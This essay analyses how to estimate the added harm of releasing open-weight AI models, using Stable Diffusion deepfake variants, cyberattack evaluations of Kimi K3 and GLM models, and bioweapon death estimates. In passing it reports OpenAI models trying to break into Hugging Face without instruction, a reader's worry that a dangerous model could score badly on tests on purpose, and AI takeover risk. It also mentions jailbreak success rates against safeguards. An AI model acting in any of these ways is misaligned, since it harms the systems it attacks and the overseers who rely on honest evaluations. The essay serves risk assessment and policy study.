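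Including every descendant counts the missing harm, but it makes Stability AI answerable for anything anyone builds from its weights for as long as copies exist, even an expensive project by a skilled team that could just as easily have started from another model. The benefits of descendants would have to count too. In the hand-labelled sample, about 90% of Stable Diffusion variants were labelled neither as deepfakes nor as sexual, though some creators probably disguised what their models were for. A developer also can't list its model's descendants before release, when it has to decide whether to release the model.

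For Stable Diffusion, the best boundary includes only modified versions that are foreseeable and cheap to make. Fake sexual images had been a known use of AI since 2017, and OpenAI had taken precautions against them four months before Stable Diffusion came out. Modifying the model soon became cheap too. But DreamBooth had not been published when the model was released, so an assessment based on the tools of August 2022 could have missed the danger to people who weren't famous. The developer can't recall the weights, so it has to forecast how far the cost of modifying them will fall while people are still using them.

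This boundary has other weaknesses. There is no agreed figure for "cheap", and once one person has paid for an expensive modification, others can download it for free. A developer that avoids looking for misuse will foresee very little of it, so the standard has to be what a competent developer would have expected. A cheap modification also won't necessarily be popular. Many hobbyists could probably have retrained Stable Diffusion 2 to produce explicit images, but few bothered while version 1 was available.

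Whichever boundary the analyst chooses, the result is a gross total that includes harm the same people would have caused with other tools. That amount was small in August 2022 but much larger by late 2024, when Flux was available.

### Counting the same harm twice

Suppose that a modified version of a model leads to 100 abusive images, and that neither the base model nor the modifier was replaceable. Removing either the base model or the modifier's work would have prevented all 100 images, so consequential accounting assigns 100 to the base developer and 100 to the modifier. If a single hosting site distributed the version, it also assigns 100 to the site, for a total of 300.

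Here the consequential figures add up to more than the total harm, because the contributors depend on each other. A LoRA file, for instance, does nothing without its base model. The figures for the four interchangeable models added up to less than the total, because each model could replace the others. Each figure here is correct for the party deciding whether to go ahead, but a regulator that collected risk reports from developers, modifiers and hosting sites would overstate the total harm if it added their figures together.

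Anyone who needs shares that add up to the total can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each party adds across every order in which the parties could have joined. With one base developer and one modifier, each gets 50 of the 100 images. If a second developer's base model would have worked equally well, the modifier gets about 67 and each base developer about 17. The consequential figures in that case would be 100 for the modifier and zero for each developer.

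People who modify a model can be replaceable too. Hawkins and colleagues found that 2,804 people had uploaded models of celebrities, and that one of them had uploaded 975. Removing that person would not necessarily have prevented all the harm from those models, since others might have made models of the same celebrities.

Lawmakers can avoid double counting by choosing who is responsible. Pandey reports that the UK has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model, and the EU has a rule for when a modifier counts as a model's provider. Holding modifiers responsible makes sense, since they often know exactly what their version is for. But attributing all the harm to them makes the base developer's choice of training data appear to add no risk.

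## Kimi K3 in 2026: a lead that lasts months

Kimi K3 is a language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026, said it would publish the weights by 27 July, and later published them. Before the weights came out, two government institutes tested how well the model could break into computers. It did better than the best earlier open-weight model but much worse than the leading closed ones. The risk its release added therefore depends on which models a misuser could already get and how soon an equally good model became available.

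### The joint assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 and compared it with leading US closed models and with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Until Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 was the open-weight model most capable of hacking.

One test, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model gets the flawed program and the official fix, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches across all the flaws. The milestones range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, which gives the attacker control of the target. A model could therefore score 32% without finishing any attack. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take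 a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI and CAISI (2026) published their results on 23 July. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) also gives the exact US score on ExploitBench, 76.2%.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited for full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
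| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so it shows that Kimi K3 can finish the attack but gives little indication of how often.

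AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had a route deliberately built into it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

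The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

They also found, using realistic tasks, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Tests of refusals can give a different impression. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same sort of work without stating a bad purpose, as an attacker could also do.

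### Two margins from one score

Kimi K3 scored 8 points more than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and 44 points less than the US models. The second difference doesn't mean that the release made anyone safer, because a person who already has a better model can ignore a worse one. For any one misuser, then:

capability added = the larger of zero and (new model's score − score of the best model that person can already use)

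That gives 8 points for someone who can use only open-weight models and zero for someone who has the US models as the institutes tested them. Shen's article in the South China Morning Post presents the results as a challenge to anxiety in Washington about Chinese open models. The results would be reassuring if most attackers had the US models in that form.

The institutes switched off the US models' filters to measure the most those models could do, but the public versions have the filters on. Few people are likely to get the performance behind the 76% score, because that takes special access or the ability to defeat the filters completely. Kimi K3 adds little skill for a state agency that can do this. For a criminal who wants to keep a model on private machines, where no company can watch, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2.

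Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy matters more than ability. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed Anthropic model, is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. But in Saxe's account, a private agent could help criminal groups with many tasks, and no single task is holding them up. They could direct teams of such agents through a break-in with only occasional supervision.

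The baseline for an amateur who uses ordinary public models is harder to choose, because it depends on how well closed models' filters work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple tricks got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and a skilled attacker would try more than simple tricks. Still, if the result is roughly right, an amateur can't substitute a closed model for an open one in this kind of work, so open models are the better comparison for amateurs too.

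An analyst who insists on a closed baseline still has to choose which model to use. In CAISI's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3 is about 6 points behind Claude Opus 4.8, rather than 44. Scores from the two rounds are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier tests and 24% in the July ones. In June, Uren (2026) argued in a newsletter on the Lawfare website that open-weight models made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. On these scores, that was premature, because the best open model a month later was still about 25 points behind Mythos at building exploits.

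Scores also leave out price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who attacks thousands of poorly defended targets may do more damage with a cheap model than with a more capable one, so a release can add to this risk without outscoring any existing model.

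### Multiplying a gap by a duration

A gap in capability adds risk only during the lead time, before an equal substitute arrives, so the simplest account multiplies the two:

added harm = (monthly harm with the release − monthly harm with the best substitute) × lead time in months

Kimi K3 led open-weight models in hacking only briefly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 and was giving selected security partners access first. Z.ai published the weights after the partners had tested the model for two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. If Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July as planned, the model's lead lasted about a month from that release, or six weeks from its launch.

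GLM-5.3 was also an easier substitute to run, with 320 billion parameters to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. More people have the hardware for it, so its release probably ended Kimi K3's lead for most misusers and gave some people a capable model for the first time.

The formula assumes that misuse starts immediately and continues at a steady rate. If criminals need two months to build tools around a new model, a one-month lead adds very little harm. But the harm can continue after the lead ends if somebody uses that month to plant a back door in widely used software.

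The formula also assumes that the release doesn't affect when the substitute arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Kimi K3 leads to four more successful break-ins a month than GLM-5.2 would, that GLM-5.3 leads to ten more than GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai was already going to publish GLM-5.3 two months after Kimi K3. Kimi K3's release then adds eight break-ins over those two months. If competition from Kimi K3 makes Z.ai publish after one month instead, the release adds four break-ins in the first month and ten in the second, for a total of 14. An analyst who counted only the four break-ins during Kimi K3's lead would conclude that Z.ai's quick reply had halved the risk from Kimi K3's release, when the reply had raised that risk by three-quarters. Nobody has shown that Moonshot hurried Z.ai in this way, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only four weeks after Kimi K3's launch, which left little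 time to react.

### How far open models trail closed ones

For a closed model, the most important lead is the time until anyone can download an equivalent. Published estimates range from two to ten months.

AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days, using a general index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared models on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

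| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3 at release | 95 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
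| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. On AISI's 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models four months older. In the long network attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Long attacks require planning and recovering from mistakes as well as security knowledge, and AISI can't tell which of these made GLM-5.2 stall. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag there was evidently longer than the seven months in AISI's headline estimate. AISI gives the long attacks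 less weight because it has fewer of them.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in hacking.

The measured lag also depends on the date when the analyst stops counting. Raschka takes an open model's score and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag then grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, when it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no open model had overtaken it.

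Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and AISI's estimates for hacking disappears when both count to the release date. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Counting from those months to October gives six or seven months. Counting to the end of August, when the weights came out, gives closer to five, which is within AISI's range. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

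The gap between public and private benchmarks may also arise because developers tune models to questions they have seen, deliberately or because the questions have leaked into the training data. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspects some of this in Kimi K3, which he finds brittle despite its excellent benchmark scores. If open models are more closely tuned to public tests than closed models are, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

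The most useful estimate for a release decision covers the kind of misuse in question, relies on tests the developer could not have trained for, and counts the time up to the day the weights come out. No estimate in the table meets all three conditions, though AISI's comes closest. Every figure in the table is the lead of closed models over open ones. Kimi K3's own lead over other open models was about a month, so putting four to seven months into the formula would overstate its effect.

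### Preparation time for defenders

AISI calls the interval between a closed model and its open equivalent "preparation time". Defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and repair weaknesses before anyone can download a similar model.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In their view, GLM-5.3 ended this head start after about five months. It may not have ended all at once, since GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October.

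Preparation lowers the marginal risk of the later open release. If defenders have fixed half of the flaws a model could find, the model is less useful to an attacker, even though its test scores are the same. GLM-5.3 would therefore have added more risk in April than it did in August, even with the same weights and attackers.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, supplied GLM-5.3 with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and produced a working attack on each of six successive versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing per version. It failed against Chrome, on which the researchers spent about $100,000 in total. They recommend shortening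 the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, but make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

A developer can also create some preparation time, as Z.ai did by restricting access for two weeks. Moonshot instead tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. But Ament and colleagues point out that early benchmark results suggested the model might be better at hacking than GLM-5.3. A model that is generally good at programming may pick up much of the skill without that data.

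Restricting the closed model also keeps it from most defenders, who are outside the programme. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools too. An incident in July gives that argument some support. OpenAI models tried to break into the hosting site Hugging Face without being instructed to. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An account that includes attacks by people without access to closed models should also include defence by people without that access.

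### If the open model learned from a closed one

In July 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable, a closed Anthropic model. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The Decoder's report on the accusation includes neither a response from Moonshot nor any published evidence from Kratsios.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about hacking, so a model trained on Fable's answers could learn a lot about programming and little about hacking. But the results would look much the same if Moonshot had instead tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks, as Clark suspects, or had given it little hacking material to learn from.

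If the allegation is true, some of Kimi K3's marginal risk is also attributable to the decision to release Fable. Suppose Kimi K3, which scored 32 on ExploitBench, would have scored 28 without Fable's answers. Its release still adds 8 points over GLM-5.2's 24. Fable's release adds 4 of those same points, because Kimi K3 would not have gained them without Fable's answers. The two consequential figures add up to 12 points, though the actual gain is 8. The same double counting arises between Stable Diffusion and its modified versions. Shapley values would split the 8 points into 6 for Moonshot and 2 for Anthropic.

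Anthropic's figure would be smaller if Moonshot could have learned as much from another company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about as capable as Fable 5, and if its answers would have worked equally well, withholding Fable would have changed little. Timing also limits the figure, because by Raschka's dates Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Fable's answers could probably have influenced only the last part of the training.

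A closed developer can foresee distillation and make it harder by watching for accounts that collect answers in bulk, so it should count the abilities that others are likely to copy as an indirect effect of its own release. If The Decoder's explanation is right, this effect is small for hacking, because the filters that keep dangerous answers from users also keep them out of a copier's training data. It could be larger for skills that the filters allow. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips subject to US export controls. If those chips made Kimi K3 possible, their supplier also contributed to its marginal risk.

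### Lambert's reassessment and "Black October"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden change. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached roughly the same level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw little public sign that much had changed.

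A series of serious security problems followed, which people called Black October. Researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, and in GitLab, a service where programmers store code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" was a poor word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works at considerable expense, and he gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted instability but not disaster. He still distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure going down, and he had seen only the first. He also notes that finding a flaw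 is one step of an attack. In the Firefox experiment, a real attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious page.

October's events are poor evidence about what open models added. A rise in disclosed flaws can mean that defenders are finding more of them. The Next Web reported that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits with closed models from OpenAI and Google, and as of 26 October SC Media UK knew of successful attacks only on a researcher's decoy servers. Lambert doesn't treat the Binance case as a sign of new danger, because thieves have robbed cryptocurrency companies for years. In August, Axios reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. That ties an attack to open tools but not to a particular release, because an agent is software that can run on many different models. To attribute any of these incidents to an open-weight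 model, an investigator would have to know that the attackers used it and what they would have done without it.

The month's events are better evidence about absolute risk than about marginal risk. Software flaws were coming to light faster than before, and Lambert cites reports that the people who respond to break-ins were under strain. Some of that strain comes from repairing software before attackers reach it, and an account of harm should include this work even when no attack follows.

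The quiet weeks before October are weak evidence as well. A month is a short time for criminals to build tools around a new model, and victims may not discover a break-in until much later. Lambert's comparison also leaves out the time defenders had to prepare. GLM-5.3 appeared after they had used Mythos for nearly five months, whereas a leak in April would have given attackers the same abilities before that work began. A calm September could mean that a leak would have done little damage, or that Project Glasswing had prevented the damage. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 could have found by itself, and how many of those vulnerabilities users had already patched by the end of August.

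## Expected deaths from an open model that helps amateurs

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights wants to know how much harm will follow, but benchmarks such as ExploitBench only produce scores. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tried to estimate that harm for models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected their open release to kill about 100,000 people a year. He wrote this in June, a few weeks after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability.

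The figure is an average. In most years such models would contribute to no pandemic, but in a rare year they would contribute to one that kills millions.

### Where the 100,000 comes from

Greenblatt's baseline is a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and closed models have good safeguards against helping with bioweapons. His estimate therefore covers a whole class of models, and one release among several may add only a very small share of the deaths he estimates.

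The baseline is also safer than the real world was in 2025. Greenblatt thought it perhaps 35% likely that OpenAI's o3, which he described as available without such safeguards, could already help substantially if someone used it well. If so, amateurs could already use a closed model instead, and an open release would have added less than he estimated.

He starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and guesses that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An extra 0.1% chance per year of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone would require an extra chance of about 0.33% per year, or one more pandemic every 300 years. Greenblatt doesn't show the rest of the calculation, but he expects much of the harm to come from extreme cases. Some pandemics would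 be worse than COVID-19, and one well-publicised attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States.

He puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, using a value of $1 million to $10 million per life. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, because most of the economic value would remain if the developer offered the same model as a closed service.

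### Why he would not campaign against release

Those numbers make open release look like a bad idea, and Greenblatt agrees it would be if bioweapons were the only concern. He worries more about AI takeover, in which very capable systems escape human control and may kill most people. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

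He thinks open weights reduce this risk in two ways. Safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model, study versions that never refuse, and examine its internal workings. Open models also make the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

Even a small benefit could outweigh the deaths. 20% of the 8.2 billion people alive is about 1.6 billion, so open release would prevent as many deaths as it causes in a year if it lowered that figure by one part in 16,000.

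Most forecasters are less pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave 10% by 2100 assuming rapid AI progress, and 2% assuming slow progress. A 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity is 82 million expected deaths, so the reduction needed to break even rises to one part in 820. With slow progress it is about one part in 160, still under 1%.

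By the same arithmetic, if open release made takeover slightly more likely, that harm could exceed all the deaths from bioweapons. Greenblatt says this could happen, for example, because open models help outside researchers advance AI in general and can reveal a developer's training methods to its rivals. He thinks the net effect is probably good, but says he does not fully justify this, because it depends on difficult questions about how much the extra safety research and public awareness are worth. His conclusion therefore depends on whether a small effect, which nobody has measured, is positive or negative.

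He won't campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would regard one as an aggressive, unilateral act by the company unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases either, because he expects the releases to help on balance and a fight with supporters of open models to be politically damaging.

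He would probably oppose open release once models could make AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast, or could copy and sustain themselves without human help. He also says the benefits of open release would be much smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

### Objections from readers

Several commenters on the forum LessWrong disputed the inputs in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*. One argued that safety researchers had barely used the weights of the largest open models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and worked mostly with models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. A developer could therefore preserve most of the research benefit by publishing its small models and keeping the largest one closed. Small models would also become dangerous later than large ones, and their developers could more easily leave biology out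 of the training data.

Greenblatt replied that he expected large open models to become more useful to researchers as the software for working with them improved. He agreed that this was uncertain and thought there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. The objection is serious for his argument because the benefits, unlike the deaths, may not depend on the most capable open model.

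Another reader pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to cause enormous damage and almost never use them. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of willing attackers greatly lowers the risk. But an extra chance of a few tenths of a percent a year requires only a small number of slightly competent attempts, and he didn't think anyone could confidently rule out such attempts. A third reader thought Greenblatt's 0.1% was too low.

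Greenblatt thought companies were somewhat unlikely to deliberately publish the weights of models capable enough to threaten human control. A commenter objected that a dangerous model might do badly on its developer's tests on purpose, leading the company to publish it by mistake.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with past deaths from epidemics. From 1900 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year, equivalent to 2.36 million people in 2025. Another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%. Grilo had little idea whether that increase was too high or too low. Greenblatt replied that he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys but thought they were not yet public.

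### What forecasters and a formal model add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* appeared the following month. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

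The experts also estimated the risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, which fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. Developers would keep the most capable models closed and protect them against tricks that defeat their refusals, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would check their customers and orders. The drop of 0.85 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of keeping models closed, because it comes from both safeguards together, and DNA checks would help against users of open models too. Greenblatt thinks better checks could remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

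Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it already matched them. Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk had risen fivefold before the results came out. But the median was again 0.3% when the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people, who had not yet learned the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning that AI had made no clear difference in the trial.

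The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so they don't contradict each other outright. Still, the second survey makes it harder to treat 1.5% as the experts' estimate now that AI has passed the test. Its participants also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less for 2028, and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

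Neither survey gives expected deaths, because the answer depends on how bad an epidemic would be. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year if each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, but 360,000 if each is as bad as COVID-19.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a formal model that does include severity. It covers attacks by individuals and very small groups, and it multiplies six quantities:

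- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share who could make a virus
- the share who could carry out the rest of the plan without failing or getting caught
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti asked what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11% and also helped with planning. In his model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained virologists are.

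| Estimate | What it compares | Chance of an epidemic per year | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open release against closed models with good safeguards | Up by somewhat more than 0.1 points, for one like COVID-19 | About 100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | AI that matches top virologists against the experts' baseline | 0.3% to 1.5%, for one with over 100,000 deaths | Not estimated |
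| Righetti | AI that coaches laboratory work and planning against the current risk | 0.15% to 1.05%, for one with at least 10,000 deaths | 12,000 |
| Median of Righetti's 11 reviewers | The same | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |

Righetti's estimate seems to be an eighth of Greenblatt's partly because the two use different statistics. Righetti's totals of 2,000 deaths a year without the new abilities and 14,000 with them appear to be medians from a simulation, while Greenblatt's figure is an average. The simulated range with AI runs from about 1,000 to 305,000, so a few very deadly outcomes pull the average far above the median. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of many uncertain numbers usually do, the averages are about four times the medians, and the added deaths would be roughly 50,000, half of Greenblatt's figure.

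That is weaker confirmation than it looks. Righetti doesn't compare open with closed models. He also co-wrote the 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used some of its answers in his model, so the estimates share some of their evidence.

### An invented example

None of these estimates is for a single release. To estimate the deaths from one release, an analyst also needs to know what existing open models already let amateurs do and how soon an equivalent substitute will arrive. The following example uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

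Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cause a pandemic and that each success kills one million people in expectation. Out of every 100,000 attempts, one succeeds without AI, three succeed with the open models that already exist, and four succeed with a new open model. The expected deaths per year are then:

- without AI: 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- with existing open models: 30,000
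- with the new model: 40,000

Compared with a fixed baseline with no AI, the new model adds 30,000 deaths a year. Compared with a moving baseline that includes the existing open models, it adds 10,000 a year. If another developer was going to publish an equal model six months later, the release adds 5,000 deaths in total, because attackers would have had the same help from then on without it.

Outsiders may then fine-tune the new model so that five attempts in 100,000 succeed. If nobody can improve the existing models in the same way, the gap grows from one success to two, and the added deaths double to 10,000. But if fine-tuning also raises the existing models from three successes to four, the gap is one again and the added deaths return to 5,000.

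| Case | Successes per 100,000 attempts, with and without the release | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, no AI | 4 and 1 | 30,000 a year |
| Moving baseline | 4 and 3 | 10,000 a year |
| Moving baseline, equal substitute after six months | 4 and 3 | 5,000 in all |
| The same, after fine-tuning of the new model only | 5 and 3 | 10,000 in all |
| The same, after fine-tuning of both | 5 and 4 | 5,000 in all |

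The last two rows assume that the later substitute is as good as the fine-tuned model. The fourth row describes OpenAI's situation when it retrained gpt-oss, but not the rival models, for its worst-case tests.

The figure of 5,000 expected deaths is an average over two outcomes. The release adds an expected 0.005 successful attacks over the six months, so there is about a 99.5% chance that it makes no difference and a 0.5% chance that it leads to a pandemic that kills a million people. If ten developers published models under these conditions and no pandemic followed, that would be almost no evidence that the releases had been safe.

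### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the estimate of 5,000 deaths with a six-month lead. Righetti's ranges suggest how far to vary the first two inputs. His 90% range for how often trained biologists would try spans a factor of 100, and his range for deaths per epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

| Input | Starting value | Added deaths with a lower value | Added deaths with a higher value |
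|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 1,000 | 500 (if 100 try) | 50,000 (if 10,000 try) |
| Deaths per success | 1 million | 500 (if 100,000) | 50,000 (if 10 million) |
| Time until an equal substitute | 6 months | about 830 (if 1 month) | 10,000 (if 12 months) |
| Successes per 100,000 with the new model | 4 | 0 (if 3) | 10,000 (if 5) |
| Successes per 100,000 with existing models | 3 | 10,000 (if 2) | 0 (if 4) |

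The number of people who try and the deaths per success create most of the uncertainty about the total. The release adds 50 deaths if both are at their low values and 500,000 if both are at their high values. Better tests of AI models won't narrow that range much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines risk as the product of the same three quantities, but for biological weapons it develops only the chance of success and gives no values for the other two. Righetti suggests that government agencies could learn more about intent from private information.

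The estimate is most sensitive to errors in the success rates, because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers. Raising the new model's rate by a quarter, from four to five in 100,000, doubles the added deaths, and raising the existing models' rate by a third, from three to four, eliminates them. A laboratory trial with 153 people cannot distinguish three successes in 100,000 from four, so analysts have to infer the gap from test scores.

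The lead time is easier to estimate. Published estimates of the lag between closed and open models range from two to ten months, and Kimi K3 led other open models in hacking for about a month.

For many decisions, the two most uncertain inputs cancel out. A developer that delays publication by three of the six months halves the added deaths, whether 100 people try or 10,000. Filtering virology out of the training data would eliminate the added deaths if it lowered the new model's success rate from four to three, even though the model would still be as dangerous as the others. Greenblatt guesses that filtering or unlearning could cut the risk from an open model two- or threefold, since attackers could train the knowledge back in. The developer still needs the uncertain inputs to decide whether 5,000 expected deaths is a plausible number and whether the benefits justify that many.

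The cancellation fails if the release changes how many people try. Suppose publicity about the new model leads another 100 people to try each year. With 1,100 attempts and four successes per 100,000, expected deaths are 44,000 a year, compared with 30,000 without the release, so the release adds 7,000 deaths over six months instead of 5,000. A 10% rise in attempts increases the added deaths by 40% because the release adds only one chance in 100,000 to each existing attacker's odds of success, but all four for each person who would not otherwise have tried.

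Some of these people may also keep trying after the substitute arrives. If the substitute alone would not have attracted them, the first release keeps adding 4,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt's worry about a wave of copycat attacks concerns this input, and Righetti allows for it by doubling the rate at which science graduates try once AI makes success more likely.

### Faster rivals, defenders and safety research

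In the invented example, suppose a rival planned to publish a stronger model after twelve months, but competition leads it to publish after ten. For those two months, six in 100,000 attempts succeed instead of four, which adds about 3,300 deaths. Releasing a much stronger model slightly earlier can therefore matter nearly as much as the original release.

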